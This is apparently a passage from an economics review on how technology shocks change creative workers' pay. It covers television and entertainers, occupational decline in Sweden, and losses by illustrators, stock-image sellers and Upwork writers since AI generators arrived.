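| 95th to 99th percentile | One-tenth of the effect at the top | Up 50 percent, but possibly no change |
| 90th to 95th | No gain | Small gain |
| 75th to 90th | Down about 50 percent | Down |
| 50th to 75th | Similar fall | Down |
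| 25th to 50th | Little change | Down |
| Bottom quarter | Modest rise | Up |

The estimates for performers just below the stars are too unstable to give a reliable figure. But both drafts find large gains at the very top and fewer entertainers earning above the average but below the 90th percentile.

The share of entertainers' income going to the top 1 percent in each local market also rose, by 57 percent, so a share of 10 percent would have become 15.7 percent. When Koenig compared only places that had television with places where the licensing freeze had delayed it, the increase was about 38 percent. These figures are less certain than the doubling because the census didn't record the highest wages exactly, and Koenig had to estimate the top of the distribution.

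Employment of live entertainers fell by about 13 percent where people could receive a television signal. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent, but there was no such fall in places that would have received signals from stations that were blocked from opening. Signals often reached towns where no shows were filmed, so entertainers there could lose their audience to television with no chance of appearing on it.

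In the February draft, Koenig finds that county fairs lost revenue from live shows when television became available, while sales of sweets and fairground rides held up. This fits the model, in which viewers replace ordinary live acts with better ones on a screen.

Top entertainers' pay grew mostly in markets where several television stations competed for them, and hardly changed in markets with one station. This finding is tentative because only about 5 percent of the 722 markets had local filming in 1949. If it is right, a wider audience doesn't raise a performer's pay much when one company controls access to that audience.

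### Who became a television star

Koenig matched 59 television stars from a 1949 yearbook to their records in the 1940 census. About 60 percent had already been in the top tenth of earners, after allowing for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5 percent had been in the bottom tenth. Television therefore mostly made stars of entertainers who were already doing well. But the sample includes only people who succeeded, so it doesn't show how likely a well-paid stage performer was to become a television star.

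A local star's success could also be brief. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, tried and failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings. A study that ended in 1950 would have counted him as an incumbent who had moved up.

For other entertainers, the census shows the distribution of pay every ten years but doesn't follow individual careers. The decline in middling pay could mean that established performers were forced into low-paid work, or that they left and newcomers started on less. Koenig's figures also cover only wages, so they exclude what self-employed performers earned from their own businesses.

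Television brought a performer's act to more people, but stations had to hire the performer to show it. A company that uses AI to imitate a singer or an illustrator may not need to hire that person. The best artists may therefore lose the advantage that made television stars rich, and some studies since 2022 have found that top freelancers lose the most. The superstar model fits AI better when the tool helps the best workers serve many more clients and those clients still want work from a particular person.

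## What happened to individual workers when their occupations shrank

Few records show how creative workers move from one job to the next. Economists have mostly tracked factory and office workers, whose experience is only an indirect guide to what happens to illustrators or musicians.

The most thorough study of this kind, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022), followed 877,324 people who were working in Sweden in 1985, when they were 25 to 36, until 2013, when the oldest were 64.

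### How the Swedish study compared workers

Edin and colleagues counted a Swedish occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures because Swedish records after 1990 sorted workers into much broader groups. The American categories separate typists, for example, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. By this definition, 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in an occupation that would later decline, including 8 percent in occupations whose decline was probably linked to new technology.

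The two groups of workers differed from the start. Among the 25- to 36-year-olds in declining occupations, about three-quarters were men, about 60 percent worked in manufacturing and only 5 percent had been to college. So the economists compared people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 pay. A stricter comparison also adjusted for official growth forecasts, the usual path of pay in each occupation, the broad type of work and the industry.

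The economists used scores from military enlistment tests to check whether the two groups of workers were comparable. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cognitive skills than other men, but the difference almost vanished among men with similar education, pay and other characteristics.

A few of the declining occupations were close to creative work. American drafters, office workers who prepare technical drawings, fell sharply in number, and digital projection replaced many film projectionists. But the results pool all declining occupations, so there is no separate figure for drafters.

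### Average losses

| Effect of starting in a declining occupation | Compared with similar workers | Compared with similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | 5 percent lower | 2 percent lower |
| Time in work | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the same occupation in 2013 | 11 percentage points lower | 4.5 points lower |
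| Total earnings of the lowest-paid third | 11 percent lower | 8 percent lower |
| Time in work of the lowest-paid third | 1.4 years less | 1.2 years less |

Between 1985 and 2013, employment in the declining occupations fell by a fifth to a third relative to other occupations. The average earnings loss of 2 to 5 percent was small by comparison, but it still equaled one to two years of a typical worker's starting pay. The average also doesn't show how losses were distributed, since a 5 percent loss could mean that everyone lost 5 percent or that one worker in ten lost half and the rest lost nothing.

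Edin and colleagues regard the range as an upper limit on the average loss. Workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology, so part of the gap reflects their gains. But the gap could also understate the loss if former typists crowded into similar office jobs and held down pay there, because the comparison group would then have lost too. When the economists dropped the broad groups that mixed declining and non-declining occupations, the estimated loss rose modestly, to between 3 and 6 percent, so crowding doesn't overturn the result.

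The losses came slowly. In the stricter comparison, workers lost no earnings in the first five to ten years, and losses were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. A worker who left during a boom may have avoided most of the losses.

A steeper decline in an occupation didn't clearly mean a bigger loss for its workers. Those whose occupations shrank by more than half lost between 1 and 4 percent of average earnings. This estimate is imprecise, and the comparison group included occupations that had shrunk by a quarter to a half, but it is a reason for caution in judging workers' losses from job counts.

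Leaving an occupation was also common in the sample as a whole, where only 29 percent were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985. The rest had changed occupation or weren't working. By that standard, it would be normal for 70 percent of a group of typesetters to have left the trade after 28 years.

In the registers, occupational decline lowered workers' chance of staying in the same narrow occupation by 11 percentage points, but their chance of staying in the same very broad type of work by only 7. This suggests that roughly a third of those who left their occupation because of the decline found a job in a related field. The rest moved to a different broad type of work or were out of work in 2013.

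Registered unemployment accounts for about a third of the working time the average worker lost, and government retraining for just under a tenth. Among the lowest-paid third of workers, the two together account for only 22 percent. The rest may have been spent searching for jobs without benefits, taking private courses or outside the workforce, but the data don't distinguish between these.

### Why the lowest-paid lost most

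The lowest-paid third are the workers who earned least within their own occupation, so a badly paid engineer would count even if she earned more than a well-paid typist. The highest-paid third in declining occupations lost little or nothing.

This result is less obvious than it sounds, because a simple model of job choice gives the opposite answer. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with typists who could become cashiers. Each worker has some ability in both jobs and starts in the one that pays her more. Her earnings, in logarithms, are

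y = π + α − c

where π is the price of the work, α is her ability at it and c is the cost of switching jobs, which is zero if she stays.

Suppose the price of typing falls and typists can switch occupations at no cost. A poor typist must be an even worse cashier, since she chose typing, but she earned little as a typist and can't lose much by moving. An excellent typist may be only a mediocre cashier, so she has more to lose. The best typists should therefore lose the most, which is not what happened in Sweden. Adding a switching cost that is the same for everyone doesn't change this prediction.

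The economists could match the data by assuming that switching costs less for people who would be good at the new job. They reason that a good cashier finds a cashier's job faster. They write the cost as C − α, where C is a constant and α is now the typist's ability as a cashier. The table shows invented figures for two typists when the price of typing falls by 0.5 (about 39 percent) and C is 1.

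| | Weaker typist | Stronger typist |
|---|---|---|
| Ability as a typist | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ability as a cashier | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss if she stays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if she moves and switching is free | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switching cost | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Loss if she moves and pays that cost | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| What she does | Stays and loses 0.5 | Moves and loses 0.3 |

In the model, two typists may both be almost as good at cashier work as at typing, but only the stronger typist can afford to move. Some excellent typists would be terrible cashiers, so they would stay too. On average, though, better typists have better alternatives, because a strong typist can also be a strong cashier, while anyone who chose typing despite being weak at it must be even weaker as a cashier.

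In Sweden, the lowest-paid and highest-paid workers were more likely to leave a declining occupation than those in the middle, although the figure for the highest-paid is less certain. In the model, this happens because strong workers leave for better options elsewhere, while weak workers leave only when they are laid off.

This explanation is plausible, but the economists didn't measure the switching cost directly and chose its form to fit results they already had. Employers might simply have dismissed their lowest-paid workers first. Either way, the finding agrees with Bessen's account, in which less skilled incumbents lose out.

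### Older workers and new software

A worker of 55 has fewer years left to benefit from learning a new tool, and may not need to learn it if her occupation will last until she retires. The Swedish results show both effects. People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of work, and slightly earlier retirement explains about half of that. Those aged 49 to 60 lost much less, because most had retired before the decline had gone far.

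Computers reached many American offices too quickly for older workers to avoid them. In *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, Hudomiet and Willis (2021) measured what they call a knowledge gap, the difference between the shares of younger and older workers in an occupation who used a computer at work. For example, if 60 percent of younger bookkeepers and 35 percent of older ones used a computer, the gap would be 25 percentage points. They calculated the gap for narrowly defined occupations between 1984 and 2017, then examined older workers' pay and employment while it lasted.

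A larger gap was associated with lower wages for older workers and a large, temporary rise in the number who stopped working. The effects were larger for women and for workers in middle-skilled jobs. Some comparisons used people in their forties in the same occupation and year, so a general slump in the occupation is unlikely to explain the results.

The gap had largely disappeared by 2017, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. While many older workers had learned to use computers, some who hadn't learned had left, and people who had used computers since their youth were becoming older workers.

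Hudomiet and Willis mention one creative trade, animation. *Snow White* took three years to make because artists had to draw thousands of slightly different pictures. Computers could later produce apparent motion almost instantly, which in their view made artistic imagination more valuable relative to draftsmanship. That may well be true of the trade as a whole, but the artists hired for their draftsmanship weren't necessarily the ones whose imagination studios wanted.

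Architecture is a more developed example. MacDonald and Weisbach (2004), in *The economics of has-beens*, built a model in which young workers learn the newest technology and older workers find it uneconomic to update their skills. The young produce more, which lowers the price of everyone's work. Young workers can make up for the lower price with their higher output, but older workers can't.

How much older workers lose depends on how much demand grows when prices fall. Suppose 20 architects each complete one project a year for a fee of 1. The ten younger ones learn design software and start completing two projects each, while the ten older ones work as well as before, so the total rises from 20 to 30. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, the fee falls to 0.82, so an older architect earns 0.82 and a younger one 1.63. If it is 0.8, the fee falls to 0.60, and they earn 0.60 and 1.20.

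Architects are badly placed because cheaper plans don't lead people to put up many more buildings. Washington University's *Advances in technology impact value of workers' skills*, an account of the research, reports that the average older architect earned less than a typical younger colleague, though one would normally expect experience to raise earnings. MacDonald got the idea for the model partly from consulting at Kodak while digital imaging undermined the film business.

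The evidence from architecture is suggestive, but it compares the pay of older and younger architects rather than following the same people over time. Some older architects may have chosen to work less. The model's assumption that older workers won't update their skills is also too strong as a general rule, because some of the film strippers who retrained in the 1990s had spent decades in the trade.

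Experience seems to lose value faster in fields that keep changing. Deming and Noray (2020) found that American graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering had their largest pay advantage at the start of their careers and lost much of it later. They argue that workers in these fields gain less from experience because they must keep learning new tasks from scratch.

### Losing a job after the requirements have risen

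An architect who doesn't know the latest software may keep her job for years because her employer knows her and her old methods still work. If the firm closes, she has to compete for jobs advertised as requiring the new software. Braxton and Taska (2022) built a model of this situation in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*.

In the model, a new technology raises both the pay and the skill needed for new jobs in an occupation. Workers who lose their jobs and have the skill get a better-paid job in the same occupation. Those without it have to take a worse-paid job in another occupation, so only workers who switch occupations lose pay. If the new jobs pay 10 percent more than the old ones and jobs in other occupations pay 30 percent less, displaced workers lose pay on average when more than a quarter of them lack the new skill, since 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25.

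Braxton and Taska measured the change in requirements by the share of online job ads that asked for computer or software skills. That share rose most for architects between 2007 and 2017, though by less than 20 percentage points in some states and more than 50 in others. Occupations with larger increases tended to have older and better-educated workers.

Those occupations didn't shrink on average, and their average pay grew faster than in other occupations. Pay within them also became more unequal. A displaced architect can therefore be unable to return to the profession even when the job market for architects is healthy. The number of typists, by contrast, fell regardless of individual typists' skills.

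When an occupation shrinks slowly, employers can rely on attrition, and workers have time to look for other jobs before they lose their own. Sudden layoffs don't give them that time. Swedish studies of mass layoffs, cited by Edin and colleagues, found that people lost 4 to 6 percent of their annual earnings in the five to ten years afterward. American studies generally found losses of 7 to 14 percent. These figures aren't strictly comparable with losses spread over a 28-year career, but slow decline does seem to cost workers less on average than mass layoffs.

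### Freelancers without an employer

The modest losses among Swedish workers do not seem to depend on the country's strong unions and heavy spending on helping displaced workers find jobs. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in American survey data, although those estimates were less precise. In Sweden, occupational decline added only about 5 to 11 days of government retraining for the average worker over 22 years. Retraining may have mattered a great deal to the few who received it, but most people who adapted must have done so in other ways.

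Freelancers lack the protection an employer can give. When a newspaper stops hiring typesetters, it protects those it already employs from competition with newcomers, and it may move them to other work at the same wage. A freelance illustrator has to compete with newcomers for every commission. Her clients can cut her fee or stop hiring her without paying severance. When she learns a new tool, she pays for the course and loses income while she learns.

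Freelancers have some advantages over employees. They are used to looking for work, and a freelancer can replace ten clients gradually, while an employee usually loses a whole salary at once. A photographer who moves from stock pictures to weddings doesn't have to change occupation, which would count as a low switching cost in the Swedish model.

The Swedish data can't show how these differences balance out. The study left out people who earned less in 1985 than a typical full-time worker earned in about three months, which would exclude many part-time artists. Its later occupation records came from public employers and a sample of private firms, so they are poorly suited to identifying designers who left staff jobs to freelance.

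Few of the Swedes in declining occupations had been to college, while many creative workers have spent years on specialized training. Edin and colleagues warn that people with such training could lose more if their occupations decline, because much of what they learned is useful only in those occupations. They also expect losses to be larger when change is faster.

The 8 to 11 percent loss among the lowest-paid third is probably a better guide than the average for a freelancer with few alternatives, and even that may be too low. But an illustrator who already teaches two days a week can ask for a third day when commissions fall.

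## Illustrators and image sellers after AI image generators

AI image generators became available to the public in 2022. They competed first for illustration jobs where a client would accept almost any competent picture on a theme, such as stock images, rough concept sketches and simple commissions. A client who wanted one character to look the same in twenty scenes still needed an artist.

By 2026 the competition had spread to routine production work. An illustrator quoted in Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* said that companies had begun using AI for generic icons and simple designs, and that it could do a four-hour job in less than a tenth of the time. The agency Hiraku Agent surveyed about 1,008 recruiters in the Japanese game industry on which jobs had fewer openings because of AI. The most common answer, from 44.6 percent, was simpler art jobs such as drawing backgrounds and props (Amber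 V, 2026, *Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs*). More than 85 percent of Japanese game developers now use generative AI, up from 51 percent a year earlier. They use it mainly for debugging but also for in-game art and other material (Haddick, 2026, *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*).

In the Hiraku survey, 45.9 percent of recruiters also saw growing demand for senior art directors who can direct and correct AI images. That job would be a clear move up for an experienced prop artist. But the two percentages are shares of recruiters, not of jobs, and one director may be able to correct as many images as several prop artists used to draw.

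### Fewer uploads to Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Artists post pictures there to attract followers, and some sell those followers subscriptions, commissions or books. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied how the generator affected artists who had posted on Pixiv before the launch.

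One study compared 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists. Comics need characters who look the same from panel to panel, and the AI image generator couldn't produce these reliably. In November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustration posts and 4 percent of comic posts were AI-generated. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the generator launched, but over the next six months illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists.

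The average illustrator posted 1.56 pictures a month, so this decline amounts to about one fewer picture in six months. The most prolific 1 percent, who had posted more than 12 a month, cut back by about 15 percent, while the least prolific half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but they call this speculative.

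The 10.1 percent decline leaves out artists who quit. Kim and colleagues dropped each artist from the data after her last post, so someone who quit in November 2022 is missing from the December data instead of being counted with zero uploads. The full decline may therefore have been larger, and the study can't show how many artists left the site.

The study compares illustrators with comic artists, separating commercial artists, who regularly linked to shops or subscription pages, from the rest. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell 14.3 percent relative to commercial comic artists, while uploads by other illustrators fell 9.4 percent relative to other comic artists. But commercial comic artists' uploads rose about 12 percent relative to those of other comic artists. Judging by the study's coefficients, commercial illustrators' uploads therefore held up about 6 percent better than those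 of other illustrators. Whether AI hurt commercial illustrators more depends on whether they would otherwise have done as well as commercial comic artists.

Human illustrators also got less attention from viewers. Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it to their own collection, and bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30 percent relative to comics. Fewer bookmarks mean fewer potential customers, but Kim and colleagues had no data on income. Earnings may not have fallen as much, because paying subscribers could be more loyal than casual viewers.

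If competition from AI caused these declines, they should be larger where there were more AI images. Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing franchises, such as Pokémon and the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A franchise with a ratio of 0.5 would typically have had a further fall of about 6 percent in uploads and 38 percent in bookmarks, compared with one with a ratio of 0.1.

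The result for bookmarks is statistically strong, but the one for uploads is weaker, since a slope that steep would appear by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100 if crowding had no effect. It makes sense that viewers reacted faster than artists, because a viewer can switch to another picture at once, while someone who has drawn Pokémon for years may carry on for pleasure.

Artists in the most crowded areas changed what they posted. Illustrators whose usual tags attracted the most AI images reduced their use of the most crowded tags by about two percentage points, from about 20 percent of the time. Artists who drew for the most crowded franchises began drawing for more franchises, though they still averaged little more than one a month.

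Artists who dropped a tag or added a new subject moved sideways at best. Those who dropped a tag may only be labelling the same kind of picture differently to keep it out of searches full of AI images. An artist who adds *Naruto* pictures to her Pokémon pictures has spread her risk, but she isn't necessarily earning more or gaining more control over her work.

Artists may also upload less for reasons mostly unrelated to sales. When the art site DeviantArt introduced its own generator in November 2022, it made members' pictures available as AI training data by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21 percent fewer works, relative to makers of physical crafts. Some may have lost viewers, while others probably didn't want to train a competitor. The artists in Lin's study were also more established than the average Pixiv user,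 which may explain why their output fell more.

The Pixiv data end in March 2023, when comic artists still had some protection because generators couldn't draw consistent characters. By March 2025, the generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o could redraw a user's own picture in a chosen style, so this protection is probably weaker now.

### Human sellers on a stock-image site

Stock photographers had already lost income to cheap agencies in the 2000s. In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image sites announced it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them. It still banned AI images from markets for pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns.

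*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used this ban to create a comparison group. It defined a market by a search keyword, such as "tennis ball", and compared 395 branded keywords with 1,445 others. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates. The table's figures from the 2025 paper are converted from regression coefficients and cover the period beginning in the seventh month after the announcement.

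| Change relative to branded markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | −32% | −28% |

The estimates changed substantially between versions, but both versions show the market growing while fewer people sold human-made pictures. Demand therefore rose strongly, but the extra sales went to newcomers and sellers who used AI.

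The fall in the number of non-AI sellers doesn't exactly measure how many sellers left. A photographer who switched entirely to AI images would drop out of the count but still be on the site. Another might move to branded markets, where AI images couldn't compete, and the count would then exaggerate the loss.

Many sellers also stopped uploading before large numbers of AI images had reached the site. In the 2025 version, the number of active non-AI sellers fell by about 16 percent in the six months after the announcement, before the policy took full effect. That was roughly three-quarters of the eventual fall. These sellers may have expected lower sales or objected to the policy, but competition from AI images on the site can't yet have reduced their sales much.

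In the 2026 figures, non-AI sales and the number of non-AI sellers fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales for those who stayed hardly changed. But the quality of non-AI images rose by 2 percent, which Goldberg takes as a sign that weaker sellers had left. Their departure alone should have raised the average, so the stronger sellers who remained probably sold less than before. They couldn't make up for this by charging more, because the site sets the same price for all images and pays sellers a third of it.

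Goldberg and Lam measured variety by representing each picture's visual content as a list of numbers, then calculating how much the pictures in a market differed from one another. In 2025 they concluded that AI had increased the overall variety of images, even though human-made pictures had become slightly less varied. The 2026 version is less favourable to AI, finding that AI images cluster around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers, while human sellers have moved into niches.

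Specializing in an unusual kind of picture may help a photographer, but working in a small market isn't enough to protect one. In the 2025 version, production in some of the smallest markets shifted almost completely to AI. The number of non-AI sellers fell slightly less in markets for pictures of people (about 20 percent) than in other markets (about 24 percent), perhaps because the site requires a signed release for anything showing a human likeness.

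### Logo designers before today's generators

Evidence from an earlier, much simpler AI system suggests that designers' options depended on their past work. *Threatened by AI* (Lysyakov and Viswanathan, 2023) examined a site where clients hold design contests. Designers submit finished work, and normally only the winner is paid. The study followed designers who had been active before the site introduced an AI system that could make simple logos.

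Some designers who had mainly entered cheap contests for simple logos left the site, while others kept entering them. Designers who had also entered contests for more complex logos or other kinds of design moved further into that work. This resembles the Swedish pattern, in which workers with better alternatives found it easier to leave a declining occupation. But many of these designers were doing more of the work they already knew rather than taking on harder work for the first time.

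Successful designers submitted more entries to each contest and made them more complex and emotionally expressive, while unsuccessful designers entered more contests without improving their designs. Both groups therefore did more work, much of it possibly unpaid.

Designers who enter harder contests may not earn more. If 30 equally good designers compete for a $300 prize, each can expect to win $10 on average. If a complex contest pays $900 but attracts 120 such designers, the average is only $7.50. Lysyakov and Viswanathan show which designers tried to move up, but knowing whether they succeeded would require data on the designers' winnings.

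Today's generators can handle much more complex designs, so this route is probably less secure. Some contest sites protect designers from rivals who use AI. 99designs' *What is generative AI and how does it affect copyright?* prohibits AI-generated content in logo, illustration and icon contests. According to 48hourslogo's *New Feature* (2026), that site has let each client decide whether to allow it since March 2026. Neither rule protects designers from clients who generate a logo themselves instead of holding a contest.

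### How many illustrators have lost income

The Freelance League of Japan published the largest survey of artists' losses in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3 percent of respondents said AI had cost them 10 to 50 percent of their income over the past year, and 2.7 percent said they had lost more than half. Those who lost income said clients wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, and often required them to use AI. Others lost contracts completely.

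The league collected 24,991 responses online in October 2025. Illustrators made up 54.2 percent of the sample and manga artists 15 percent, according to Amber V in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. Neither account mentions random sampling, and even a sample this large can overrepresent people with a grievance and miss those who have already quit.

Surveys elsewhere give higher figures, partly because they ask different questions. In the table, the results of the spring 2026 survey by the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association are from Asia Business Daily. The British illustrators' figure is from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), and the photographers' figure is from Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*.

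| Survey | Respondents | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 creative workers | 12% lost at least a tenth of their income |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, March–April 2026 | About 300 visual creators in Japan | 22% lost some income |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | Illustrators in the UK | 46% had lost work to AI |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | About 600 members, mostly British and European | 58% had lost commissions to AI |

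The two Japanese surveys differ less on severe losses. In the Nikkei survey, a fifth of those whose income had fallen, or about 4.4 percent of all respondents (13 people), said their sales had dropped by half or more, compared with 2.7 percent of respondents in the league's survey. Nikkei's respondents answered about six months later, so some of the difference may reflect a worsening market. About half of Nikkei's respondents reported no change in income, and 9 percent reported an increase.

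The British illustrators' figure, 46 percent, had risen since 2025, but it measures lost jobs, not lost income. It includes any illustrator who loses one book cover to AI and finds another the following week. The Association of Illustrators also told respondents to its 2026 questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, that the results would support its campaigning, and asked them to share the survey, so people with losses to report had more reason to take part.

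The photographers' survey suggests that losing work does not always mean earning less overall. The share who had lost commissions was the same as in 2025, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. Yet respondents also reported a 10 percent rise in income over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Some may have replaced the lost commissions with other work, and a few people doing very well may have raised the average. One member's turnover had fallen by more than 60 percent.

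The financial losses are also hard to estimate. PetaPixel gives a total of £1,012 million, which at £34,900 each would require about 29,000 photographers, but the association has around 3,000 members.

Income can also fall for reasons other than AI. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that income growth was declining among 1,500 illustrators surveyed worldwide, but it doesn't establish that AI was the cause. There is stronger evidence that creative workers are unusually affected by AI. AdverTimes's *業務領域への生成AIの影響「すでにある」各業界のフリーランスでクリエイティブ職がトップに* (2026) reports on a mid-2026 survey of 1,000 Japanese freelancers by the union federation Rengo, in which people in creative jobs were the most likely to say that generative AI was already affecting their work.

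So far, more artists seem to be looking for extra income than giving up creative work. About 10 percent of the league's respondents had looked for income outside creative work. In the Nikkei survey, 6 percent had decided to stop creative work or were considering it. Artists who had already stopped would mostly be missing from both surveys.

### Who adopted the image generators

Most people who posted AI images on Pixiv were newcomers, meaning illustrators who joined after the launch. Kim and colleagues counted existing illustrators as adopters if AI generated more than half of their posts after the launch. Fewer than 0.5 percent qualified, or at most about 3,300 people. Among newcomers, 23,145 posted mainly AI illustrations. Newcomers produced almost 90 percent of all AI-generated content.

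Incumbent artists who adopted AI tended to be relatively new to Pixiv. By the study's estimate, artists with five more years on the site had about 60 percent lower odds of adopting. Adopters also posted more often than other artists before the launch and were more likely to draw original subjects than fan art. These figures exclude artists who used AI for a sketch and painted over it, so actual use was probably higher.

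Newcomers who used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the average incumbent. Recent AI illustrations received fewer bookmarks each than human ones, 63 a month compared with 75, but an average AI newcomer could still collect about eight times as many in total as an average incumbent. Much of this competition for viewers came from people who weren't trying to make money from it. Only 1.75 percent of AI newcomers regularly linked to commercial sites, compared with 2.33 percent of incumbent illustrators.

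In the Freelance League of Japan's survey, 62.9 percent of respondents said they didn't use AI and had no plans to. The software company Adobe is more optimistic. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), its report, says that working creatives have adopted AI for specific parts of their jobs and that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months. However, Adobe sells AI image tools, and postings don't show whether existing illustrators got the jobs.

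*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional illustrators used AI. The tool helped them make quick progress at first, but further effort improved the picture much less than it would have without AI. Many chose to save time and accept a lower final quality.

Skipping the finishing work can be sensible for an illustrator paid by the job, if she can fill the time saved with more commissions at the same fee. But that work may be what distinguishes her from a newcomer with the same software. Clients who notice how quickly she now works can also ask for a lower fee, as some Japanese clients already do.

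A better study of adopters' pay would compare the same illustrators' fees, hours and total income before and after they started using AI. The 9 percent of Nikkei respondents who earned more may include both successful adopters and artists who benefited from avoiding AI. In the same survey, 24 percent said clients had asked them to prove they hadn't used it.

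## Freelance writers, editors and translators after AI text generators

Websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer log every job that writers, editors and translators find through them. These records are better than surveys of illustrators, which rely on artists to report their own income. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could paste in an article and get a corrected version for free. Economists used the sites' records to check whether clients still paid people to do this work.

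### What a freelance platform records

On Upwork, a client posts a job, freelancers apply, and the client hires one, often for only a few days or weeks. A client who decides to use ChatGPT instead can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone or wait out a notice period. A company with a staff copyeditor would probably take much longer to make the same change, partly because the copyeditor also does things ChatGPT can't. Upwork profiles publicly list past jobs and pay, so researchers can follow the same freelancer from month to month.

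Data from freelance platforms miss work that freelancers find elsewhere. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also warns that these sites cover a small part of the labour market and largely exclude work done in teams. Many people use the sites only for a side income. In the largest study of individual freelancers, writers and the workers they were compared with earned an average of about $181 a month on Upwork.

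### Contracts and earnings on Upwork

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 79,000 freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing. They made a similar comparison for about 81,000 freelancers around the 2022 release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, with designers, image editors and artists as the affected group.

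| Change relative to less affected occupations | Writers and editors | Designers and artists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting a job in a given month | −1.2 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |
| Jobs per month, among those who got any | −4.7% | −1.8% |

A coincidental slump is unlikely to explain the losses, because two different tools, released months apart, had almost the same effect on two different groups of workers. The losses also grew over the following months. The estimated drop in writers' earnings is less certain than the drop in jobs. When Hui and colleagues stopped adjusting for each freelancer's ratings and past work, the estimated drop in earnings shrank to 3.5 percent and could not be distinguished from zero.

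The 2 percent figure probably understates the fall in jobs. Most freelancers got no work in most months, and a percentage change from zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but leaves small ones almost unchanged. A fall of 0.02 on that scale is therefore close to 0.02 of a job. The average freelancer started only 0.35 jobs a month, so the loss is nearer 6 percent than 2. In the paper's appendix, two models designed for counting events put it at about 14 percent for writers and, with much less certainty, 3 to 5 percent for designers. The earnings figure has a similar problem, since it would change if the economists had measured pay in cents instead of dollars.

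The losses also look smaller than they were because the study's data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts before April 2023, and because some of the comparison workers may have lost jobs to ChatGPT too.

### Did successful freelancers lose more?

Writers who had earned more on Upwork before ChatGPT's release lost more work and income after it, but the difference was small. By the study's estimates, a writer who had earned twice as much as another lost an extra 0.35 percent of her jobs and an extra 1.2 percent of her income. For designers, the extra losses were about 0.8 percent of jobs and 2.3 percent of income.

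A widely repeated version of this finding is wrong by a factor of about a hundred. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each extra 1 percent in past earnings meant a further 0.5 percent drop in jobs and 1.7 percent drop in income. The same error appears in the paper's text. At that rate, a writer who had earned 10 percent more than another would have lost roughly 17 percent more of her income. The regression uses logarithm-like scales for both past earnings and later losses, so the correct figures for a 1 percent difference are 0.005 percent for jobs and 0.017 percent for income.

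Results for other measures of success were mixed. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about 14 percent of their earnings by the study's measure, compared with 5 percent for writers without it. The badge made no clear difference for designers, nor did the number of past jobs for either group. The economists had badge data only from April 2023, after the losses had begun.

The way the study measured work may account for some of the extra loss. Suppose one writer gets work in 40 months out of 100 and another in 5, and each loses a tenth of it. The busy writer loses four months and the other loses half a month. On a scale that barely changes small numbers, the busy writer's loss looks eight times as large, although both lost the same share. Freelancers with high past earnings were presumably busier, so they had more work to lose. Successful writers clearly lost work, but these results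 don't establish that they lost a larger share than other writers did.

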